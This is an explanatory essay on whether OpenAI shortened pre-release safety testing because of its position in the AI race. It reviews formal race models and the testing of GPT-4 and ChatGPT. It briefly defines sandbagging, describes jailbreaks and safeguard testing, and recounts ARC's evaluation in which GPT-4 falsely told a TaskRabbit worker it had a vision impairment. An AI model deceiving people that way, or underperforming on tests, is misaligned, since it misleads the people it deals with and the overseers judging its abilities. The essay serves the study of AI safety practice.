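# Compressed Safety Testing at OpenAI When Rivals Were Close

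## OpenAI, safety testing and the question of race position

OpenAI is the American company that develops ChatGPT and the GPT language models behind it. Like its main rivals, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, it tests each major model before release. Testers look for dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour, and check whether the model's safeguards hold. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, about a week testing GPT-4o in May 2024 and, by some testers' accounts, only days testing o3 in April 2025.

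Most observers described OpenAI as the leader of the field over those two years, which makes its record of compressed safety testing odd. A leader can more easily wait than a developer that has fallen behind, so one would expect it to hurry less. There are two competing explanations, and both depend on race position, meaning a developer's model capability relative to its rivals' at a given date.

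The neck-and-neck hypothesis is that a smaller capability gap (written Δ in formal models of races) between the top two developers causes both to do less safety work, whichever is ahead. The lagging hypothesis is that trailing the leader by a clear margin causes a developer to do less safety work, while the leader keeps to its normal standard however close its rival is.

Corner-cutting here means doing less safety work than the developer's rules or testers call for, in order to release sooner. A short test does not prove corner-cutting, because the new model may differ little from the last one, or software may now do in a day the testing that once took people a month.

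Both hypotheses predict that a leader with a long lead will be careful, so that case cannot distinguish them. A leader with a close rival can, because only the neck-and-neck hypothesis predicts that it will cut corners. A developer far behind can also distinguish them. The lagging hypothesis predicts that it will cut corners, but under the neck-and-neck hypothesis it gains little by doing so, since saving a few weeks will not win it the lead. OpenAI has seldom been far behind, so evidence on that case has to come from other companies. Supporters of either hypothesis can cite a developer that has just slipped to a close second, unless they strictly limit "lagging" to being behind by a clear margin.

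### What testers do, and what time buys them

Capability tests measure whether a model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first set of rules on such risks, sketches two such tests, neither of which can be run overnight. In one, trained biologists try to write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, some with only a search engine and others with GPT as well, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. In the other, people in a hacking contest work with a version of ChatGPT that can run commands on a computer, and testers measure how much their scores rise.

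In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model by hand, looking for failures that nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o. Its staff then turned the weaknesses found in earlier checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) into tests for later ones. In safeguard tests, the model's protections are switched on and testers try to get round them, either with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, or by training the model further until it stops refusing. In external evaluation, an organization outside the company does some of this work itself. Two such organizations are METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

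Extra time matters most for elicitation, the search for the conditions under which a model performs best. Success at a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failure may only mean that testers have not yet found the right prompt, tools, computing time per answer or extra training. Scores also fall when the test set-up has a bug or the model refuses a task it could have done, and somebody has to read the results closely to catch either problem. A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its ability because it is being tested.

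A hurried capability test tends to underestimate what a model can do. Every jailbreak that testers have no time to find also makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, so both errors favour release. OpenAI's framework includes a worked scenario of underestimated capability, in which staff discover a much better prompting technique and raise their forecast of the next model's hacking ability to the highest risk level.

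The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives one official figure for how much time is enough for safety testing. An appendix describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and test methods, including time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The chapter is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the Code, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Signatories also promise to give external evaluators adequate time, but they may go without external evaluators if the new model is no riskier than one already assessed or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

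The European figure of 20 days is a non-binding example, and it came too late to guide the testing of GPT-4, GPT-4o or o3. It is still useful for comparison. GPT-4o's week of testing was a quarter of that figure, and GPT-4's six months were more than six times as long.

### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI published the framework on 18 December 2023. It dealt with catastrophic risk, which the company defined as economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or severe harm to many people. Staff were to rate every frontier model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself or do AI research without human help. Roughly, a model rated medium for weapons if it gave real help to experts, high if it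 gave such help to anyone with an introductory university course in the subject, and critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known threat.

The results went into a scorecard with two ratings per category. The pre-mitigation rating described the model without safeguards, and OpenAI committed to measuring it on the "worst known case", including versions that staff had trained specifically for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation rating described the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if this second rating was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if the rating was high or below. (The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is worded more loosely, saying that a model with high capability cannot be released until its risks are "sufficiently minimized".) Staff were to test before, during and after training, including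 whenever effective compute (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled.

A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that leadership appointed from across the company. The panel's chair passed its recommendation upwards, the chief executive or someone he designated made the decision, and the board of directors could reverse it. Leadership could also decide without the panel, so the panel could not block a release by stalling. Unless the board stepped in, the person responsible for the company's commercial position therefore also decided whether testing was sufficient. OpenAI foresaw some strain and planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to see how staff would hold up under "the pressures of our business or our culture".

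OpenAI set no minimum number of days for safety testing. Staff could complete a scorecard in a week without breaking any rule on timing, as long as they had run the tests. On 21 May 2024, eight days after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches", but it did not say how much.

### Fewer days, fewer tests, earlier checkpoints, late reports

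Accounts of rushed testing conflate different practices. A developer can keep its list of tests but allow fewer days for them, which first harms elicitation and the interpretation of results. More staff or better automation can make up for part of that loss. A developer can also run fewer tests, leaving a risk category unrated or an external evaluator without access. Adding staff to the remaining tests does not make up for the missing ones.

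Testing an earlier checkpoint and releasing a later one is harder to judge. Two versions that differ only in the last stretch of their basic training will behave much alike. Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and use its abilities well, can change more. Even so, testers may learn more from four weeks with a nearly finished model than from three rushed days with the final one, provided the developer leaves a margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous. OpenAI's 2023 rules relied instead on the post-mitigation rating, which testers can give only to a model with its safeguards in place. An early checkpoint is therefore a weaker basis for release under those rules than under rules with a built-in margin.

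Developers sometimes publish a model's system card, the report on its safety tests, late or not at all. A missing card doesn't change how much testing was done. It may break a promise of openness, and it keeps outsiders from finding out whether the developer also spent fewer days on testing, ran fewer tests or tested fewer checkpoints, but by itself it is weak evidence of corner-cutting.

A testing window runs from when testers receive a model to its release, so its length depends on who the testers are. A company's own staff may have the model for months before an external evaluator sees it. Comparing six months of work inside OpenAI with a few days of external testing therefore exaggerates how much testing time has fallen.

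### Measuring race position

Two public measures of who was ahead cover the whole period. The older is the score from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into chess-style ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

The lead at the top is now far smaller than that. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's best model at 1527 for 16 to 22 November 2026, and the best model from any other developer, Meta's Muse Wonder, at 1511. With a 16-point lead, Google's answer beats Muse Wonder's about 52 times in 100.

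The main limit of the Arena score is that people vote for what looks helpful. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that such votes only weakly reflect whether an answer is correct, honest or safe. They can also fail to separate a newer model from an older one. In the same November ranking, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 1503 with Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had released in February.

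Developers can also influence their scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and argued that picking the best of many variants inflates a rating. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Arena disputed the size of the effect, estimating that it is about 11 points after 50 such tests and 3,000 votes and that it fades as new votes come in. But 11 points would be most of the gap between Google and Meta. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several variants, but the score of a model tested this way is preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

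The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses no votes. Epoch AI, a research institute, computes it from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

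where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting the equation to all known results at once puts every model on one scale, including models that never took the same test. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

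The index's weak point is its reliance on a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede cannot capture a model's abilities. A specialised model can score low despite great skill in its own field, and one trained towards the benchmarks can score too high. Past scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data.

Subject to those limits, the index shows the lead changing much more often after GPT-4. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, though some of these changes fall within the margin of error. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale, equal to about four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year.

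Neither measure shows what a company's leaders believed when they set a release date. They may have feared a rival's model that no outsider had yet tested, and the ECI history was reconstructed from later data. That history still gives an idea of how much of a developer's lead careful testing would take up in a close race. The four weeks in the European Code equal 8 percent of GPT-4's time in the lead, but more than half of the seven weeks that a typical leader has had since.

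## What race models predict for a leader and for a laggard

Researchers use formal models of technology races to predict how much of a lead a developer will give up for safety. Each developer in a model has a level of capability, chooses how careful to be, and assigns values to winning, losing and disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own.

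Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. The model's predictions are close to the neck-and-neck hypothesis if developers know each other's capability, and close to the lagging hypothesis if they do not.

### When developers know each other's capability

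Each developer has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 no more than a disaster.

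Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by the gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success. The runner-up therefore gains by undercutting the leader if

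$$s-\Delta > s(1-e),\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e before this happens, and in equilibrium it stops there. If the gap Δ is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

With e = 0.5, a gap of 0.4 gives the leader a safety level of 0.8, and so a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

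Suppose that complete testing takes ten weeks, that each week of testing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a safe release, and that the leader's model is ready four weeks before its rival's. With e = 0.5, the rival values the leader's success half as much as its own, and the leader tests for eight weeks. The rival could release first only by testing for less than four weeks, and the resulting success chance of just under 40 percent is worth no more to it than the leader's 80 percent chance. If the head start shrinks to one week, the leader can test for only two weeks before the rival would find it worthwhile to release first.

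Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's safety level but not the runner-up's. For the leader to stay at Δ/e, the runner-up's safety level must be Δ/e − Δ, which makes their scores equal. If the runner-up were any more careful, the leader could raise its own safety a little and still win. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, derive the same quantity, written as (1 − e)Δ/e, from a more general model. The runner-up's safety is 0.4 in the first example and 0.1 in the second, against 0.8 and 0.2 for the leader.

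The model therefore predicts that a small gap makes the leader less safe, but not that leaders are less safe than laggards. The runner-up is always less careful than the leader, by exactly the gap, although its carelessness causes no disasters in the model because it never wins. So comparing two companies on the same date is a weak test of the neck-and-neck hypothesis. A better test is whether one company's safety work shrinks and grows with its lead.

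In this model, a developer that has fallen far behind has no reason to cut corners. Once the gap exceeds e, the level of enmity, overtaking even a leader that takes every precaution would require more risk than the win is worth. The exception is a race of extreme enmity. At e = 1, the formula sets the runner-up's safety to zero for every gap below 1 and the leader's safety equal to the gap. The laggard would therefore be reckless at almost any distance, and the leader would become reckless too as the laggard got close.

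### When each developer knows only its own capability

In the private-information version, a developer knows its own capability x. About each rival it knows only that capability lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. With n developers, the equilibrium level of safety is

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1}$$

up to a limit of 1. The reasoning is that extra risk costs a developer something only if it wins, since a loser's safety has no effect on the outcome. A weak developer will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by taking a gamble that might win it the race. A strong developer would be gambling with a victory it can already expect. With two developers and e = 0.5, the divisor is 1.5. A capability of 0.3 then gives a safety level of 0.2, and a capability of 1.2 gives 0.8.

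Nobody can see a rival's actual position here, so it makes no difference. A strong developer keeps to its high safety standard even when an equally strong one is right behind it. This is close to the lagging hypothesis, except that low capability drives the risk whether or not anyone else is ahead.

The overall risk of disaster also depends on what developers know about capabilities, but more knowledge can raise or lower it. For two developers with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the paper's formulas give a 42 percent risk when capabilities are public and 56 percent when they are private. At μ = 2, where capability counts for more and risk-taking for less, privacy is safer, with a risk of 19 percent compared with 23 percent when capabilities are public. If developers do not know even their own capability, both choose complete safety at these values. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information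 about capabilities can be a hazard.

AI companies fall somewhere between the public and private versions. Rivals can see where a released model ranks on public measures such as the Arena score, but only the developer and those it gives access can see an unreleased model. The public version fits a company that has just seen a competitor catch up, and the private version fits one that is guessing what a competitor will release next month.

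### When a small lead does not guarantee a win

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery and colleagues drop that assumption. In a draft whose published version appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024, they let developer 1 win with probability

$$\frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1)+\exp(m k_2)}$$

where k is a developer's score, c − s, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of luck. At m = 6 a score lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and as m grows without limit the model turns into the original one.

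The neck-and-neck effect persists under this change. In simulations with public information, Emery and colleagues fixed one player's capability at 0.5 and varied the other's. The winner's expected safety was lowest when the two were equal. With private information, only players of low capability had a strong incentive to cut corners, as before. Higher decisiveness made the drop in safety at equal capability much larger, because cutting corners then brings a greater advantage.

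The more general finding is that learning about a rival can make a race more or less dangerous. Developers cut corners if they discover they are level and relax if they discover they are far apart. In simulations with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information was the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness was above about 6. In less decisive races, the relaxing effect was larger.

Emery and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk, which is realistic for AI because a company in third place still releases its models to the public. Their simulations put up to half the weight on the loser's safety, and the race became more dangerous as that weight increased. This is because losers tend to be low-capability developers that took more risks, and because each player has less reason to be careful when part of the outcome depends on someone else's precautions. If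 this is right, a laggard's short testing matters for public safety even when the laggard has no prospect of overtaking anyone.

### When a laggard gambles and when it waits

None of the models above includes a decision about when to release. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on races between states, comes closest to modelling one. In each period, two players decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Knowledge has three levels, and a player moves up a level by chance. At the third level, the technology is safe. A player can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is risky, or a weaker version that it understands better. A player gets 0 for winning and −e for losing, and a disaster gives both players −1.

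In one race model, two players who have both reached the middle level may deploy a weaker version that they understand well. If one player is a level ahead, the laggard does not have that option, because the weaker version is the best it can build and it does not yet understand it. To compete at all, it must deploy that version anyway.

Whether the laggard gambles on deploying before its technology is safe depends on the enmity between the players and the chance that its cruder technology will settle the race. If both are high, the laggard gambles, and the race becomes safer once the laggard catches up. If either is low, the laggard waits, and the danger comes later, when the two are level and both deploy. If enmity multiplied by that chance is very small, neither player deploys anything until it is safe. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases in which cautious deployment carries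 little risk and full deployment carries a moderate amount, and their calculations suggest that it holds more widely.

In one numerical example, with e = 0.3, both players always deploy the most powerful version they have if each such deployment carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. These results assume the safest equilibrium wherever there are several, so real players might act less safely. Better safety techniques can therefore backfire, because players may deploy a somewhat safer technology earlier.

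Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level will probably not risk being caught cheating, and those who are hopelessly behind give up. The runner who cuts across the course is behind but could still win by doing so. This usefully corrects the lagging hypothesis, which treats every clear margin alike. It implies that corner-cutting should peak among developers who are moderately far behind and be less common among those further back.

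In their model, a leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. The leader's short testing would then be a response to a rival that is behind and taking risks, but an observer could easily mistake it for the effect of a close race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing, and both hypotheses can hold in the model. A racing state accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe very bad. When the gap is wider and they consider a catastrophe bad enough, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If they consider a catastrophe even worse, both pause. Unlike Armstrong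 and colleagues' model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing, which makes it possible for the leader to pause voluntarily.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a similar pattern of a patient leader and a hurrying follower. In its model, two firms earn continuous profits that rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time. In the paper's "pacing equilibrium", the laggard always develops at full speed. The leader may advance some distance past the safety threshold, then pause until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the firms draw level close enough to the threshold, both slow to the pace at which safety knowledge improves.

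There is also a racing equilibrium, in which both firms always go at full speed, whatever the gap. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are possible in between. In one worked example from the middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing at once. The loss is small, but a profit-maximising firm will not accept it. The leader's choice depends mainly on whether it expects the rival to slow down after catching up.

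Secrecy has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model from the one that Armstrong and colleagues found. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer that delay, the harder pacing is to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's developers choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Companies that release several AI models a year can react to rivals, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more relevant to them, although its firms choose how fast to develop, not how long to test.

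### The number of rivals

In the public-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader responds only to the runner-up, so a third or fourth competitor matters only if it narrows the gap between the top two. On average, adding competitors narrows that gap. With n developers, the expected gap is μ/(n + 1), so when μ = 1 it falls from 1/3 with two developers to 1/6 with five.

In other models, the number of firms has its own effect. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the industry's resources, a larger part goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they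 race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result in a model of identical labs. Each lab chooks how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at one lab ruins them all, but each of N labs counts only one Nth of the danger its own speed adds. The labs also compete for a commercial prize that early arrivals are more likely to win. In Gan's illustrative scenario, each lab puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows,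 when there are four. The result depends partly on how Gan divides up the danger. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of risk, each may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

Race models differ on what one careful company could achieve. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to safer and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's three-lab scenario, when one lab almost completely stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, but it would fall to 6 percent if the same limit applied to all three labs.

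Gan's model assumes identical labs, so it makes no separate predictions for leaders and laggards. Neither does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which assumes a symmetric race between two players. Both are still relevant to OpenAI's record because the leading labs drew closer together as their number grew. If testing windows shrank over those years, the models with many firms would explain it without reference to race position.

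### "Neck-and-neck" in the economics of innovation

Economists were studying level competitors long before anyone modelled a race to build AI. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this work to the patent-race models of the 1980s. Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) modelled races in which firms watch and respond to each other's progress, and a firm that falls behind may become discouraged. In 2001, Aghion and co-authors built step-by-step innovation into a model of economic growth. In that kind of model, a lagging firm must catch up before it can overtake, and firms that are level are called "neck-and-neck".

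Race models describe effort, usually spending on research. Neck-and-neck firms try hard because one more step would put them ahead, while a firm far behind has less to gain from the same step. These models do not include the risk of disaster. A company that works harder because a rival is level might hire more safety testers as well as more engineers, so evidence that close competition speeds up innovation does not show that it shortens safety testing. Predicting that greater effort leads to corner-cutting also requires assuming that safety and speed compete for the same time, staff or computing power.

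Laggards also try harder when they cannot see their rivals' progress than when they know they are behind, according to work by Bimpikis and co-authors that Emery and colleagues cite.

### One finish line and a winner who takes all

The weakest assumption behind the neck-and-neck prediction is that the race can be won only once. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first powerful AI ends the contest, so the losers get no second chance. OpenAI and its rivals competed over a series of releases, and a company that lost one round could win the next. First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands often after GPT-4.

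In the model, a less final defeat means lower enmity (e), which makes the leader much safer. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 if e is 0.5 and 1 if e is 0.1. Even a very close race is harmless if losing matters little. The neck-and-neck hypothesis therefore requires both a small gap and a belief among the company's leaders that this particular release matters a lot, for instance because customers won now will stay, or because a small lead will grow into a large one.

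Some later models vary the size of the prize. Roussel and colleagues let the winner's advantage range from nothing to everything, and find that a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. They cite *Against racing to AGI* (2025) as challenging the idea that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage. That paper also describes a drawback of racing that arises even if nobody skips a test. If developers move twice as fast, newer models replace each generation in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to make use of it.

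Gan's scenario suggests that labs might hurry even without a winner-takes-all prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize only 55 percent of the time. A lab that arrives a month after two tied rivals still has a 31.7 percent chance, compared with 33.3 percent if all three arrive together. A month of extra testing would therefore lower its chance by only 1.6 percentage points, yet the labs still race. When Gan makes the prize independent of speed, they cut their capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.33 percent. But he chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at 50 percent, so the scenario shows that a modest prize can be enough to make labs race, but not that it does so in practice.

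The models also assume that a disaster is shared and that developers take it fully or partly into account. Much of what safety testing catches is less severe, such as a chatbot that harms some of its users, and the developer bears only part of that harm. Such a company would test less than the models predict, wherever it stood in the race. Stafford and colleagues checked the opposite case, in which the harm falls mainly on whoever deployed the technology, and found the same pattern of gambling and waiting.

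Armstrong and colleagues also simplify by assuming that each unit of safety always requires giving up one unit of capability. If automation speeds up testing, a developer can achieve more safety with the same head start, and a close race need not lead to corner-cutting.

### What each model predicts we should observe

- Armstrong and colleagues, public information: the leader's safety work shrinks when a rival gets close and recovers when the lead widens. The runner-up does less than the leader throughout.
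- Armstrong and colleagues, private information: weak developers cut corners and strong ones do not, even if an unseen rival has drawn level.
- Emery and colleagues: news that a rival is level shortens testing and news that it is far away lengthens it, most strongly where a small lead is likely to decide the race.
- Stafford and colleagues: a developer somewhat behind releases early if it badly wants to win and its model is good enough to do so. One that is far behind waits. A gambler that catches up becomes more careful.
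- Roussel and colleagues: level rivals both race. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the laggard races.
- Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: the laggard goes at full speed. The leader either does the same or slows down and lets it catch up, and is less likely to slow down if unreleased models stay secret for long.
- Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan: developers hurry more as serious competitors are added, whoever is ahead.
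- Harris and Vickers, and Aghion and co-authors: firms put the most effort into research when they are level. Their models contain no prediction about safety testing.

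## GPT-4 and ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023: testing with no close public rival

Critics who call OpenAI's later testing short usually compare it with the testing of GPT-4, which the company finished training in August 2022 and released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI was then far ahead of its rivals, so GPT-4's long testing fits both hypotheses. Two other events from those months are more informative. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. By some accounts, its investor and partner Microsoft also tried a version of GPT-4 on users in India before the companies' joint safety board approved it.

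### Who tested GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the company spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. Training ended about seven months before the release, and staff had already begun some safety tests on checkpoints by then.

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. The experts attacked early versions of GPT-4 by hand, staff added safeguards, and another round of attacks followed. Staff also built automatic tests to quickly compare how often different versions produced hate speech, advice on self-harm or help with crimes. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts were mostly highly educated or from industry, with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced what they looked for.

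The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Its researchers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. In one task, the model had to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at the full task of surviving and spreading by itself.

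ARC could not train the model further for these tasks, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own extra training before anyone could reliably judge what that version could do in this area.

### What testers found and what OpenAI changed

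Testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about weapons and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. It also gave useful feedback on plans for acquiring materials. But many answers were vague or wrong, especially when testers asked for instructions with several steps, and testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them.

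OpenAI then trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. Human raters ranked its answers, and a second GPT-4 model graded some of them against written rules, so that training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The released model was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of sentence openings, it produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5.

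Those figures compare two generations of model, so they do not isolate the effect of the months of safety work. OpenAI's paired examples come closer to doing so because they compare an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered suggestions and the launch version refused. But OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate particular risks, and some jailbreaks still worked at launch. One of the most effective put the harmful instruction in the system message, the text a software developer uses to set a model's role.

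A person who tested GPT-4 later told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only about two months into testing. If that is right, a week of similar work would have missed them. But this is one anonymous recollection, and OpenAI did not publish the dates of its findings. The delay might also reflect when the right expert joined or when somebody built the right tool, in which case a better-prepared team could find the same capabilities sooner.

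### How good a baseline GPT-4 is

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the same newspaper's reporting, which contrasts six months for GPT-4 with days for o3. The six months cover the whole company's work, while the days are the time that some testers had. During those six months, OpenAI was also training GPT-4 to behave better as well as testing it.

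ARC's testing of GPT-4 also had two of the faults that critics found in later releases. The Decoder lists complaints that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of final models, and that it did not give its newer models the extra training needed to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI gives a date for only one test of GPT-4's launch version, an internal red-teaming exercise on 10 March 2023, four days before release, although staff had already tested several similar versions.

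ARC's test would have been incomplete under the rules OpenAI published nine months later, which called for measuring a model in its "worst known case". GPT-4 is a good baseline for how long OpenAI once worked on a model's safety before release, but a weaker one for how thoroughly OpenAI tested its models.

### Where rivals stood

No public model matched GPT-4 when it came out. Google launched its chatbot Bard the same month, as the AI Now Institute notes, but GPT-4 kept first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for almost a year. About 18 months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and a rival's release of a better model. The six months of safety work took up about a third of that time.

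People in the industry thought the lead was shorter than that. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, as saying that nobody was ahead "by more than two to six months". Meta had an interest in playing down OpenAI's lead, and LeCun was speaking before GPT-4 was public. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), published on launch day, also describes increasingly heated competition among technology companies.

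If OpenAI's leaders shared LeCun's estimate of the largest lead they could hope for, they tested GPT-4 for at least that long, which would count against the neck-and-neck hypothesis. If they instead knew how far ahead they were, both hypotheses predict the long testing. Most of the known evidence about their beliefs comes from a different product.

### The ChatGPT launch

In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks, according to a *New York Times* story by Kevin Roose that Picciano (2023) reposted. The order confused some employees because they had spent the year working towards GPT-4, which was nearly ready after months of testing and which the company planned to release in early 2023. The chatbot would use the older GPT-3.5. According to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison's summary of Roose's story, OpenAI released the chatbot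 mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

The fear had some basis, since Anthropic had trained a chatbot in 2022 but not released it. No rival had released anything comparable, though, so a public ranking would have shown no threat. OpenAI hurried because of what it believed others might release. This fits the model of Emery and colleagues, in which developers respond to what they learn about a rival, better than the private-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a strong developer that cannot see its rivals has little reason to hurry.

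It is less clear that OpenAI cut corners on safety. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a launch so quiet that many employees, including some in safety functions, did not notice it. That suggests no company-wide safety review took place, but it does not show that anyone skipped a test. OpenAI also held GPT-4 back and released a weaker model that it understood better, which is close to the cautious option in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

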